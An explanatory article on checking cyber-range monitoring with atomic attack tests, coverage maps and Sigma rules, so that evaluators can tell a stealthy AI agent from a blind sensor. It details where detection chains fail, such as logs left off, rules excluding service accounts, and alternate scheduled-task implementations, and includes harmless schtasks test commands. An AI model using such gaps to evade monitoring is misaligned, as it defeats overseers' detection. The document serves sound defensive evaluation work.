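# Verifying cyber range sensor coverage with atomic adversary emulation tests

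## What has to work before an absence of alerts means anything

A cyber range is a network built for running and observing attacks. Companies and governments have long used ranges to train security staff. AI evaluators now use them to measure how far an AI agent can get into a network on its own, and some also want to know whether it could do so unnoticed. One way to check is to install security monitoring in the range, let the agent attack and count the alerts.

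If a run produces no alerts, the agent may have moved carefully enough to avoid detection, or the monitoring may have been unable to detect it because someone left a log switched off or never connected one of the servers to the alerting system. In the second case, the result shows a gap in the range's monitoring, and it would be wrong to credit the agent with stealth. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators can carry out known attack actions before the agent's run and check whether the monitoring detects them.

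### Ranges and sensors

A cyber range can combine real equipment with virtual machines, and may include working web pages, email and simulated internet traffic, according to *Cyber Ranges*, an introduction from NIST, the US standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps, starting from the intruder's first access to the network.

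Before ranges, evaluators relied mostly on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute wanted something larger because a typical challenge runs on a few Linux containers that are all visible to one another, and almost never includes good defensive monitoring. Ghanem thinks an agent's ability to avoid monitoring is probably the first thing to check when assessing this kind of risk. A range can include Windows machines, firewalls between parts of the network, false leads and security products, but its builders must deploy the security products realistically enough to show whether the agent triggers them.

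A sensor is any component that observes activity in the range. Some sensors, such as firewalls, web proxies and packet-capture tools, sit at the edge of the network and observe the traffic that enters and leaves. They are easy to install because there are few places to put them. But *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) points out that a defender who relies on them may miss anything an intruder does between two machines inside the network, and can learn little from encrypted traffic to ordinary websites even at the edge.

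Other sensors, such as the operating system's audit log, run on individual computers, or endpoints. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products also run there, monitoring processes, files and connections, and can flag or block what they find. When a sensor collects data matters as well as where it runs. Strom and colleagues describe an intruder who loads a remote-access tool into a legitimate Windows process without writing anything to disk, then opens a command prompt and works through it. A tool that takes periodic snapshots of the machine might catch the loaded code if it is still running when a snapshot is taken, but it would miss the injection itself and everything the intruder did at the command prompt between snapshots.

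Sensors produce telemetry, which is a record of events, whether or not they look suspicious. An alert is a notice that a rule or product raises when it flags some of that activity as suspicious. Larger networks usually send telemetry from many sensors to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores it and runs detection rules over it.

A range's sensors can record an entire intrusion without raising an alert. Most telemetry never leads to one, and defenders would not want it to. For example, both intruders and administrators use schtasks.exe, a Windows program that schedules other programs to run later, so an alert on every use would bury the few that mattered. MITRE, the American non-profit that publishes the best-known catalogue of attacker behaviour, distinguishes telemetry from alerts when it evaluates security products. According to the security vendor Cynet's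 summary of the scale, a product scores "none" if it presented no data about an action and "telemetry" if it presented data without any sign that the action was malicious. It reaches "general" only if it flagged the action as malicious or abnormal.

### From action to alert

An intruder who controls one Windows machine can run a program on a second by copying it across and using schtasks.exe to create a scheduled task there. Strom and colleagues list the traces this leaves. The schtasks.exe process starts on the first machine, the first machine opens a connection to the second, and an entry for the task appears in the second machine's task folder. The program then starts at the scheduled time, and whatever it does next leaves further traces. Seven things have to go right for any of this to reach an evaluator as an alert.

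The action has to execute. The intruder needs valid credentials, administrative rights on the second machine and a way to copy the file. If any of these is missing, there will be no new task for a sensor to record. A test script can fail in this way without a clear sign that it has. Splunk's *Atomic Red Team*, a page of attack data from the maker of a widely used SIEM, covers four scheduled-task tests from December 2020 and lists the outcome of each as "Return value unclear". The tester therefore has to check the target machine for the task itself. Security products can also interfere with execution. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that in early trials Microsoft's EDR product killed some attack actions before they had produced any telemetry.

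Next, a sensor has to be in a position to observe the action. If the action takes place between two machines inside the network, a sensor at the edge won't detect it. That sensor will still report other traffic normally, so the gap is easy to miss. The same thing happens if the range's builders install EDR on the workstations but forget the servers.

The sensor must also record the event, which depends on its settings. *Scheduled Task*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, recommends the dedicated Windows task scheduler log as a source, where event 106 records a new task's name and the user. The main Windows Security log can also record task creation, as event 4698, but only if an administrator has turned on the relevant auditing. Without that setting, the log still fills with other events and so appears to be working.

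Then the record has to reach wherever the detection rules run. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos recalls that a client in Germany complained that his team had failed to detect certain activity. The client had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems.

When a record arrives, software has to parse it into named fields such as user, process and command line. If two sources use different names for the same field, a rule written for one will find nothing in the other, and the search will return an empty result rather than an error message. A field can also be missing. Mitropoulos gives the example of logs that show a process starting but omit its command-line arguments. For schtasks.exe, those arguments distinguish creating a task on another machine from listing the tasks on one's own.

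A detection rule has to match the activity being tested. Splunk's *Scheduled Task Deleted Or Created via CMD* looks for schtasks.exe running with options that create or delete a task. To reduce false alarms, it matches only when a suspicious parent process, such as a command prompt or script interpreter, launched the program, and it excludes service accounts (the accounts that software uses to run itself). These filters are sensible on a busy network, but an agent that had taken over a service account could run exactly the command the rule is meant to detect without triggering an alert.

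Finally, the alert has to reach the evaluator. It may stay in a security product's console if nobody exports the results, or arrive after the evaluator has closed the record of the run. Real organisations have a similar problem. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency staged attacks on two critical infrastructure operators, one received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

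If each of the seven links worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 70 per cent of actions would end in an alert (0.95 to the seventh power is 0.698). Real failures are seldom random in this way. A log that is off misses the same kind of event on every run, so repeating the agent's attack ten times and getting no alerts each time does nothing to rule out a blind sensor.

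### One technique, many implementations

An evaluator needs a list of attacker behaviours to test a range's sensors against. The usual starting point is ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of such behaviours, which grew out of the research that Strom and colleagues describe. Its two main levels are tactics, which are the intruder's aims, such as stealing credentials or keeping access after a restart, and techniques, which are the means to those aims. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. According to Mitropoulos, the version for company networks has 15 tactics and more than 200 techniques, though the numbers keep changing; the tactic of keeping access had 23 techniques one week and 22 the next.

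MITRE describes the techniques in its ATT&CK catalogue without reference to particular tools or malware, because tools change faster than behaviour. This makes the catalogue durable but each entry broad. For example, *Scheduled Task/Job* gives several ways to create a scheduled task in Windows. An intruder can run schtasks.exe or use the graphical Task Scheduler. Some have used a wrapper for Microsoft's .NET framework, and others a Windows programming library called netapi32. An intruder can also create the task through Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a built-in system for administering machines, including by running a command in the PowerShell scripting language that uses WMI.

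All of these count as one technique and produce the same scheduled task, but they leave different traces along the way. An intruder who uses WMI never starts schtasks.exe, so Splunk's rule has nothing to match, even though Splunk files it under the ATT&CK number for scheduled tasks in general. A sensor that reads the task scheduler's own log has a better chance of detecting the task, since that log records the task's creation and not the program that requested it.

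An implementation, which practitioners often call a "procedure", is one behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. Deciding what counts as distinct takes some judgement, because the PowerShell command and a direct call to WMI may look alike to one sensor and different to another. But a test of one implementation is no substitute for testing the others. The security-testing firm NetSPI complains in *Painting a Threat Detection Landscape* that people misread MITRE's product evaluations by taking success against a single procedure as coverage of the whole technique.

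### Positive controls and the coverage map

Laboratories routinely check that a negative result was not caused by a faulty test. Suppose a technician tests a water sample for a certain bacterium by spreading it on a plate of nutrient jelly and leaving it in an incubator overnight, and nothing grows. The water may be clean, but the jelly may also have been a bad batch, or the incubator may have been cold. So she prepares a second plate at the same time, with bacteria that she knows to be alive. She can treat the empty plate as evidence that the water is clean only if the bacteria on the second plate grow. Otherwise, she throws out both results.

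In a cyber range, a positive control is an attack action that the sensors should detect. The evaluator runs it to show that they would have responded to such an action. It can be as small as an atomic test, a short script that carries out one implementation of one technique.

A single positive control establishes little. In the laboratory case, growth on the second plate is evidence about that species, on that jelly, in that incubator, and another species might need different food. Likewise, an alert on schtasks.exe doesn't show that the sensors would detect the use of WMI, and an alert on a workstation doesn't show that a server with different settings would produce one. A rule that fires on everything would also pass every positive control, and rules that seem to work on a test network without users can flag what administrators do every day. For this reason, Strom and colleagues developed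 and tested their detection rules on a part of MITRE's live corporate network, with about 250 machines and people doing their normal work. Most ranges have no real users, so evaluators need to at least check that the sensors are quiet before a test begins.

Because each control covers so little, evaluators need many of them and somewhere to keep the results. A coverage map is a table that gives one of four results for each tested implementation, host and sensor. "Alerted" means that the whole chain held. "Logged only" means that the sensor recorded the action but no alert came out, so the fault, if it is one, lies towards the end of the chain. "No record" means that the action demonstrably took place and the sensor's records contain no trace of it. Everything else is "untested", and that includes any test that failed to execute, since a sensor cannot miss something that never happened. The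 first three correspond roughly to the grades in MITRE's product evaluations. A few rows from an invented map might look like this:

| Implementation | Host | Sensor | Result | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| schtasks.exe from a command prompt | Workstation | EDR | Alerted | Yes |
| schtasks.exe from a command prompt | File server | Windows Security log | No record | No |
| PowerShell by way of WMI | Workstation | EDR | Logged only | No |
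| netapi32 library | Workstation | EDR | Untested | – |

The map has a separate column for blocking because a product can stop an action without alerting anyone, or raise an alert and let the action proceed. Blocking also prevents a test from producing evidence about the rest of the range. Strom and colleagues explain that the defenders in MITRE's exercises began their search weeks after the simulated attack, partly because stopping the attackers in real time would have kept the team from learning how many ways there were to detect them.

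Filling in such a table takes work. The six routes to a scheduled task, on three hosts with two sensors each, make 36 cells, and scheduled tasks are only one entry in a catalogue of hundreds. Most cells in any real table will be marked "untested".

This has become urgent because AI agents can now complete whole attacks in ranges, and the ranges are only starting to acquire defences. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI has since built what it calls a series of harder ranges (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The hardest, Zero Energy, ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team to respond to it, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber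 range* (2026).

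## Coverage estimated from detection rules and log inventories

Running a separate test for every cell of a coverage map is slow. An evaluator can get a first estimate without running any attacks by reading the range's detection rules, listing the logs its machines are supposed to send, and working out which attacks should raise an alert. Companies do this for their own networks, usually with ATT&CK as the checklist. Many report the result as a percentage of techniques covered, which is easy to misread.

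### From tag to heatmap

A detection rule consists of a search query and metadata. Sigma, a public collection of rules from many contributors, uses a format that works with different SIEMs and lets rule writers add ATT&CK labels as tags. In an example from the software company Timescale's documentation, the query matches when PowerShell starts with the word "DownloadString" in its command line, which often means that someone is fetching a script from the internet. The rule's tags give the tactic, "execution", and the technique number, T1059.001, which is ATT&CK's entry for PowerShell. A program can extract the technique numbers from a folder of such rules and colour in the matching boxes on a chart of ATT&CK to produce a coverage heatmap. The heatmap leaves out rules that have no ATT&CK tag, even if they work well.

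Analysts typically choose the tags using their own judgement, as Virkud, Inam and colleagues explain in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024). A tag therefore records what an analyst thinks the rule is meant to detect, and the rule may never have fired on a real attack.

The heatmap in Elastic's SIEM shows a darker box as the number of matching rules rises, counting only rules that the user has installed and mapped to ATT&CK. Five rules for slight variations on one PowerShell command produce a darker box than a single rule that catches nearly everything. According to Elastic's *MITRE coverage*, version 19 of ATT&CK replaces the tactic Defense Evasion with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so users may have to update the mappings of their own rules. Comparing two heatmaps therefore requires first checking that they use the same version of ATT&CK.

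A coverage heatmap can mark a broad technique as covered because of one narrow rule. Virkud and colleagues reproduce a Splunk rule that matches RDPWInst.exe, a tool intruders can abuse for remote desktop access, when it runs with certain options. Splunk tagged the rule with Remote Services, a technique that also includes logging in over SSH and several other protocols. An intruder who used SSH would not trigger the rule, but the heatmap would still show Remote Services as covered.

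### What the logs could support

A detection rule finds nothing if the log it searches is missing, so some teams estimate coverage from their logs instead. ATT&CK lists the kinds of event that can help a defender detect each technique, such as the start of a process or the creation of a file. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, counted how many techniques each kind of event can help detect. Process creation came first with 452 (a figure that must include sub-techniques), followed by command execution with 209 and file creation with 174. A team whose range records process starts could claim some visibility of several hundred techniques from that log alone, but recording an action does not mean that a rule will flag it.

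DeTT&CT, a free tool from the Dutch bank Rabobank's cyber defence centre, scores data source quality, visibility and detection separately. Data source quality describes the log itself, such as whether every machine sends it and whether it has all the fields it should. Visibility describes whether the logs that arrive would contain traces of a particular technique, and detection describes whether anything would raise an alert on those traces. The training organisation SANS has built a scorecard on the same three dimensions.

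If every machine in a range sent complete process logs but the SIEM had no rule for scheduled tasks, the range would do well on the first two scores and badly on the third. An evaluator would then expect a scheduled-task test to end as "logged only". A single combined score would hide the missing rule. It would also hide the opposite problem, a good rule for a log that nobody collects.

Filling in the scores takes a lot of work. DeTT&CT doesn't map its data sources to Windows event logs, so the analyst has to do that by hand. Black Lantern Security's *Mapping Windows Audit Log Settings to MITRE Data Sources for Rabobank-CDC DeTT&CT* offers a worksheet that matches each Windows audit setting to its event numbers and data source. NVISO's *DeTT&CT* (2023) describes considering the tool for a live network but deciding against it, because someone would have had to enter the network's hundreds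 of existing detection rules manually. A newer program, Dettectinator, automates that step, but if it takes the techniques from the rules' own tags, any mistakes in the tags will carry over into the inventory.

Averages can also mislead. WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, a self-assessment from the Western Australian government, measures coverage as the share of assets that send each kind of data. This is sensible for a large organisation, but a range where nine of ten machines send their process logs would score 90 per cent, and the tenth could be the file server that an agent has to go through to reach its goal.

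An inventory should also list the fields in each log. SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file's contents), although those logs don't contain hashes.

A careful inventory can reveal problems like this before anyone runs a test. *Sigma Logsource Coverage*, part of the documentation for the security monitoring platform Security Onion, lists the log sources that Sigma rules require and marks file access as "not reliably collected". It considers two endpoint sensors, Elastic Defend and Microsoft's free logging tool Sysmon, and neither records file access in general. A Sigma rule that needs those events won't trigger on that platform unless the range's builders add more auditing.

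Researchers at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense have tried to work out the minimum set of logs a defender needs. Cunningham and Feffer (2026) deal with techniques that look much the same whether an intruder or an administrator uses them. The team collected candidate logs from ATT&CK, public rule sets and a database of sensors, and scored them on six measures. Three describe the log itself: how rich its data is, how much volume it generates and how quickly it reports an event. The other three depend on the technique: how hard it is for an intruder to evade detection, how many implementations the log can reveal and how much it helps a defender judge intent. The team treated cost separately because it varies so much between organisations. The builders of a range could use such scores to decide which logs to switch on first, but they would still have to check that each machine sends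 them.

### Why covering the same technique can mean catching different attacks

Virkud and colleagues wanted to know whether the percentage of ATT&CK techniques covered is a good measure of a security product. They took the October 2022 rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and counted how many of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK had at least one rule. They did the same for Sigma but reported it separately, because its rules are crowdsourced and may not all go through the same quality checks.

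| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK tags | Techniques with at least one rule | Share of all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the commercial products. Three of the researchers read the ATT&CK entries for these techniques and tried to work out why. They found no effective way to detect 21 of them, often because a rule would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 are aimed at systems other than the computers these products run on, and 8 take place on other people's platforms. For example, an EDR product on an employee's laptop can't detect a stranger reading the company's social media posts. A vendor could raise its percentage by adding bad rules for some of these techniques without making its customers any safer.

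Many of the techniques counted as covered had only lower-risk rules. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines how likely an alert is to be a real attack with how much damage the attack could do. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the rules with high or critical scores, Splunk's coverage fell from 52 to 25 per cent and Elastic's from 48 to 26 per cent. Evaluators should decide before the agent's run whether an alert from a low-risk rule counts as detection, because deciding afterwards would let them choose the result they prefer.

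The team then compared the techniques that the three commercial products had assigned to the same threats. They searched the rule descriptions for the names of malware, software vulnerabilities and hacking groups, and found 37 that at least two products mentioned. For 19 of these, no two products shared any techniques, and the labels matched perfectly for only one of the 37. The rules for FIN7, a hacking group, were labelled with 14 different techniques across the three products, none of which appeared in more than one product.

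Some of this disagreement may arise because a group like FIN7 does many things and each vendor wrote rules for different ones. But Virkud and colleagues also found nearly identical rules with different tags. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for nslookup.exe, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses, and the two rules differed by only one command-line option. Elastic tagged its rule as a technique for communicating with machines the intruder controls, while Splunk tagged its rule as a technique for stealing data. Both tags are reasonable, but analysts investigating the same command could reach different conclusions about what the intruder was doing, depending on which product they used.

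The nslookup.exe rules show that two products can detect the same command but appear to cover different techniques. Products credited with the same technique can also detect different commands, because each needs only one rule to get credit. For scheduled tasks, one vendor's rule might match schtasks.exe and another's might match WMI.

Virkud and colleagues compared the text of the rules without running any attacks, so their results don't show which product would have caught FIN7. A product may catch a threat with a general rule even if none of its rules mention that threat by name. A MITRE staff member told them that the variety of labels could be a good thing. That seems fair when an analyst uses the labels to understand an alert, but someone who counts them to measure coverage needs them to be consistent.

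### Counting implementations

One way to improve the measure is to count the different implementations of each technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) presents the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's attempt to do this, which treats two implementations as distinct if they follow different steps or interact with the system in different ways. Renaming a file doesn't create a new implementation, but creating a scheduled task by editing the Registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings, does. Editing the Registry may bypass the service that normally creates tasks, in which case even the task scheduler's own log might not record the task.

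The Center listed the implementations by combining ATT&CK's descriptions and examples with tests from Atomic Red Team, Red Canary's free library of atomic tests. A large language model broke this material into steps and described them in a common vocabulary. The resulting catalogue makes it possible to calculate implementation coverage, the share of a technique's known implementations that a set of rules can detect. In Feffer's example, the rules detect two of a technique's eight implementations, so coverage is 2/8, although a heatmap would show the technique as covered.

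This is a large improvement, although the denominator depends on what the catalogue contains and how finely it divides implementations. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) builds on a comparison of five tools for session enumeration (finding out who is logged on to which machines). The tools reach the same result through different function calls, and people could disagree about how many implementations they represent. The fraction also gives every implementation equal weight, even if intruders use one far more than the rest. And since the catalogue draws on known attacks and published tests, a score of 8/8 would leave out any method that an AI agent invented. An evaluator who picked tests from Atomic Red Team could miss the same methods, because those tests draw on some of the same material.

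Feffer pairs implementation coverage with a measure of detection quality, which has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an intruder to avoid or alter what a rule matches. Precision is how well the rule separates malicious activity from normal use.

*Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0*, an earlier release of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project, divides robustness into five levels. The last column of this table illustrates the levels using scheduled tasks.

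| Level | What the rule depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that is easy to change | The name of the task |
| 2 | A tool the intruder brought along | An option found only in the intruder's own program |
| 3 | A tool already on the machine | schtasks.exe running with the option to create a task |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some implementations | A request to the task scheduler service to create a task |
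| 5 | Behaviour common to every implementation | A new task entry in the Registry |

To evade a level 4 rule, an intruder needs a substantially different implementation. A level 5 rule should be impossible to evade, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. However, ordinary software also creates scheduled tasks, so a rule that raised an alert on every new Registry entry would be robust but very imprecise. A rule that matched the name of a task created by one known piece of malware would be precise but easy to evade.

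For an AI evaluator, an alert from a rule that depends on a file name is weak evidence that the rule would catch an agent that chose another name. A rule's poor precision is also easy to overlook in a range, because ranges seldom have ordinary users to set off false alarms.

The Center has automated the analysis in its Detection Coverage Calculator. The calculator takes a set of rules in Sigma format, identifies the log fields each rule uses, and compares them with the system interactions in the catalogue to see which implementations the rule could detect. It then looks up robustness and precision scores for those fields in a prepared dictionary and puts the results in a spreadsheet. The field mappings that Feffer describes are for Sysmon and Windows Security events, so the calculator should be most useful for Windows machines. It is of little use for an EDR product whose maker keeps the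 detection logic private.

*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a companion case study from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs and found that their ATT&CK mappings alone did not show the depth or quality of their coverage. Virkud and colleagues had reached a similar view of commercial rules by comparing their tags.

### Choosing what to test

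A coverage estimate based on detection rules and log inventories is most useful for deciding which tests to run. *Welcome to my sigma redcannary cover project*, by a developer called frack113, lists Atomic Red Team tests and marks whether a Sigma rule should trigger on each. For example, it shows a matching rule for compressing files with WinZip before stealing them, but none for compressing a single file with gzip on Linux or macOS. An evaluator who has loaded the Sigma rules into a range could use the WinZip test as a positive control and the gzip test to check whether the range still records an action that no Sigma rule flags.

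The evaluator can also use the rules and the log inventory to write down the expected result of each test before running it. An unexpected result then helps locate the fault. If a test that should have raised an alert leaves no record, the fault is probably in the logging, and rewriting the rule is unlikely to help.

Evaluators can use implementation coverage to spread tests across a technique's implementations. Suppose the rules for a technique detect two of its eight implementations, and the evaluator has time for four tests. Running four versions of the schtasks.exe command would mostly test the same rule. It would be better to test both implementations that the rules should detect and use the other two tests on ones they should miss. If one of those produces an alert, a sensor or rule outside the analysis detected the test. This can easily happen with an EDR product, since many now use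 machine learning as well as written rules.

Even a good estimate can't establish that a range's logs arrive and its rules fire. CardinalOps found that 13 per cent of the rules in the SIEMs it studied could never trigger, because of badly configured log sources or missing fields, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*. CardinalOps sells software for managing detection rules, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the faults it describes are common. Many Sigma rules are also experimental and need tuning, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary*, which recommends Atomic Red Team and CALDERA, MITRE's attack emulation platform, for testing detections.

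Suppose one of the two rules in the 2/8 example searches for event 4698, and the range's builders turned on auditing for it on the workstations but forgot the file server. On the server, the rules can detect at most one of the eight implementations. The calculator would still give 2/8, because it analyses only the rules, not the server's settings. Until someone runs a test there, the server's cells in the coverage map have to stay "untested".

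## Single-technique tests run in the range

Evaluators can fill the file server's cells in the coverage map only by creating a scheduled task on the file server and observing how its sensors respond. They can write their own test commands, and sometimes have to, but Atomic Red Team has ready-made ones for more than two hundred techniques.

### What an atomic test contains

Red Canary put the first tests online in October 2017. Smith explains in *Red Canary Introduces Atomic Red Team, a New Testing Framework for Defenders* that the company chose the word "atomic" because each test is a small component that harmlessly imitates one attacker activity. Smith was thinking of security teams that lacked the staff or expertise to simulate an attacker themselves.

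Smith's example uses regsvr32.exe, a program on every Windows workstation that intruders can misuse to bypass script controls. The tester runs one command, notes the time and checks what the sensors recorded, which might be a network connection, a changed file or nothing. If no rule fired, the tester writes one and runs the command again. An evaluator preparing to measure an AI agent uses the test only to find out what the range's sensors currently detect. According to Red Canary's documentation, the library's main objective is to check whether monitoring can produce useful telemetry, so a test that ends as "logged only" still serves that purpose.

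The early tests were plain documents. Within about nine months the team had converted them to YAML, a structured text format that both people and programs can read, as Beyer, Smith and Haag describe in *Introducing the Next Chapter of Atomic Red Team*. In September 2018 contributors began work on Invoke-AtomicRedTeam, a PowerShell program that runs the tests automatically. It became a separate project in February 2020, according to Donohue in *Invoke-Atomic leaves the nest*. It also works on macOS and Linux machines that have PowerShell installed.

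The library has a folder for each technique, as Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* explains. The file for scheduled tasks, Atomic Red Team's *T1053.005*, contains twelve tests. This table shows the parts of the sixth, which creates a task through WMI.

| Part of the test | Purpose | Entry in the WMI test |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Links the test to ATT&CK | T1053.005, Scheduled Task |
| Platform | Lists the operating systems it runs on | Windows |
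| Inputs | Holds values the tester can change | The path of an XML file that defines the task |
| Prerequisites | Lists what the machine needs, with commands to check for it and fetch it | The XML file |
| Executor | Names the program that runs the commands and any special rights they need | PowerShell, with administrator rights |
| Attack commands | Carry out the action | A WMI call that registers the task |
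| Cleanup commands | Undo the action | A command that removes the task |

Many of the twelve tests are similar. Six create the task with schtasks.exe and differ mainly in what the task runs, when it runs and on which machine. Two use PowerShell's scheduled-task commands, two make the same WMI call, one uses an Office macro and one writes the task directly into the Registry. None of the test descriptions mentions the netapi32 library or the .NET wrapper, although ATT&CK lists both, so an evaluator who wants to fill those cells will have to write the tests.

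A test's commands can differ from its description, so both are worth reading. According to its description, the fourth test creates a task that opens a command prompt at 20:10, but its commands create one that opens the Windows calculator when someone logs on. An evaluator who waited for a command prompt at 20:10 would wrongly conclude that the sensors had missed it.

The library's README lists 1,790 tests. Beckstead, in *Run Atomic Red Team detection tests in container environments*, had earlier counted 1,139, covering 224 techniques. The library is strongest on ordinary computers. Red Canary found it hard to extend the tests to cloud services and containers (isolated packages of software that share one machine's operating system), though it has since added some for both. Beckstead found that even the existing tests need a lot of setup in containers, because the files and network addresses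 each test expects must be present.

The public detection rules also cover Windows better than other systems. frack113's list of atomic tests and matching Sigma rules includes 20 tests that delete or overwrite logs on Linux, macOS or FreeBSD, and none has a matching rule. In a Linux range that relies on Sigma, many tests will run correctly but be "logged only" at best.

### Preparing the range

An evaluator first lists the techniques that could help the agent reach its goal in the scenario. If the agent starts with an ordinary user's password on one workstation and has to reach a document on the file server, the list might include stealing an administrator's password from memory, logging in to the server remotely and creating a scheduled task on it. It should also include routes that the range's builders didn't plan, because the agent could take them. Phishing can be left off if the range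 has no simulated employees to target.

The evaluator then chooses several implementations of each technique, using the implementation catalogue from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. For scheduled tasks, a reasonable selection from the library would be one test each with schtasks.exe, PowerShell and WMI, plus the one that edits the Registry.

Next the evaluator stops changing the range and records its configuration. The record should include the version of each sensor, the rules loaded in the SIEM, the audit settings on every host and the exact copy of the test library. Each test has a permanent identifier, which is safer to record than its position in the file. The record should also include the ATT&CK version. Version 19 came out on 28 April 2026, and the library switched to it on 2 May, according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026).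 *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) notes that the new version moved Registry modification, file deletion and process injection to different tactics. Results grouped by tactic in March would therefore be hard to compare with results from June.

EDR products are harder to freeze because many receive new detection logic from their makers over the internet. If the evaluator can't turn off these updates, the best remedy is to run the tests shortly before the agent's run and repeat a few of them afterwards.

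The evaluator also has to synchronise the clocks of all the machines and sensors. If the file server's clock is ten minutes slow, a search of the five minutes after a test will miss the server's records, and the evaluator may mark a working sensor as "no record". The same error can occur when one log uses local time and another uses universal time. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can set its clock back, so the evaluator needs to check the clocks after every restoration.

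The last preparation is to write down what each sensor should record. Donohue does this in *Test your visibility into the top 10 ATT&CK techniques* for a test that uses the Windows program mavinject.exe to load code into another process. A process monitoring tool should show that PowerShell and mavinject.exe ran. A tool that monitors code libraries should record that the test's library file loaded, and a tool that monitors calls to Windows functions should record the three calls that carry out the injection.

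Once everything else is ready, the evaluator should take a snapshot of every machine before anyone installs the testing tools, so that restoring the snapshots removes the tools.

### Running the tests

Each run needs a unique marker, which is a random string that appears nowhere else in the range. In a scheduled-task test the marker can be the name of the task. The library's second test always calls its task "spawn", so the evaluator would edit the command to something like this:

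`schtasks /Create /SC ONCE /TN q7f3x /TR C:\windows\system32\cmd.exe /ST 20:10`

A search for "q7f3x" will then separate the records that contain the task's name from the machine's other activity. The marker shouldn't contain the word "atomic" or a technique number, since a detection rule could match either. The graph-based mapping study had a similar problem when it used the library to test whether AI models could match telemetry to ATT&CK techniques. The command that launches a test can contain the technique number, which would reveal the answer. Some actions, such as reading another program's memory, have no convenient place for a marker, so the evaluator has to identify their records by host, account, process number and exact time.

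The evaluator runs the test from an account with the same rights that the agent would have at that point in the attack, then checks that the action took place, because a successful exit code only shows that the command finished. For a scheduled task, the evaluator can list the tasks on the target machine or look in its System32\Tasks folder, where Windows keeps an XML file with the same name as the task. The check can't rely on the sensor under test. If it did and the sensor missed the action, the evaluator would conclude that the test had never run and mark it "untested" on the map instead of "no record". Red Canary's *Introducing AtomicTestHarnesses* describes a companion tool that runs variations of a technique and checks that each one executed.

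After a test, the sensors need time to respond. A log entry might reach the SIEM within seconds, but some detection rules run only every few minutes, and an EDR product may send data to its maker for analysis before raising an alert. The evaluator should set a waiting time in advance, perhaps 30 minutes, and allow at least as long after the agent's run. The evaluator then searches every sensor, including those that were not supposed to record anything, and saves the raw records with the result.

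The command above creates a task immediately, but the task won't open a command prompt until 20:10. Red Canary's guide has a more convenient version that repeats every three minutes, followed by a command to delete the task. A tester who pastes both lines together will probably delete the task before it runs. The sensors could then record the task's creation but not the program it was meant to start.

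The evaluator then restores the snapshot and runs the test again. A few repetitions can expose intermittent faults, such as a log forwarder dropping records when it is busy, although the number needed to support a particular claim is a statistical question. Restoring the snapshot each time also prevents one test from affecting the next. *CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that reconstruct attacks from evidence, also uses reproducible starting states. Its builders run atomic tests in a range with host and network logging, and keep the telemetry to compare with the evidence.

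Some runs should be negative controls, which are benign actions that ought not to raise an alert. A good control for scheduled tasks is to create one that an administrator might want, such as a weekly disk check. According to Red Canary, current Windows systems commonly have more than 100 scheduled tasks before anyone adds one. If the disk check sets off the same alert as the atomic test, the alert shows that the sensor can detect new tasks but not that it can pick out a suspicious one. The evaluator should also use the test runner to do something trivial, such as print a line of text. An alert would mean that the sensors had reacted to the runner.

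### Creating a scheduled task in three ways

The table below gives the expected results for three harmless tests. It assumes that the range's builders have turned on the relevant auditing and that the network sensor can observe traffic between the workstation and the file server.

| Method | Windows Security log | Sysmon | Network sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| schtasks.exe on the file server | Event 4698 | Start of schtasks.exe; new Registry entries | Nothing |
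| PowerShell's Register-ScheduledTask on the file server | Event 4698 | New Registry entries, but no schtasks.exe | Nothing |
| schtasks.exe on the workstation, creating a task on the file server | Event 4698 on the file server only | Start of schtasks.exe on the workstation; new Registry entries on the file server | A connection from the workstation to the file server |

These results are illustrative because they come from documentation, not from measuring all three tests in one range. The Security log column is based on Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created*. Correia (2026) adds in *Windows Task Scheduler event IDs* that Windows records event 4698 on the machine that receives the task, even when the command came from another machine. Since Windows 10 version 1903, the event has also included a field that distinguishes local from remote requests.

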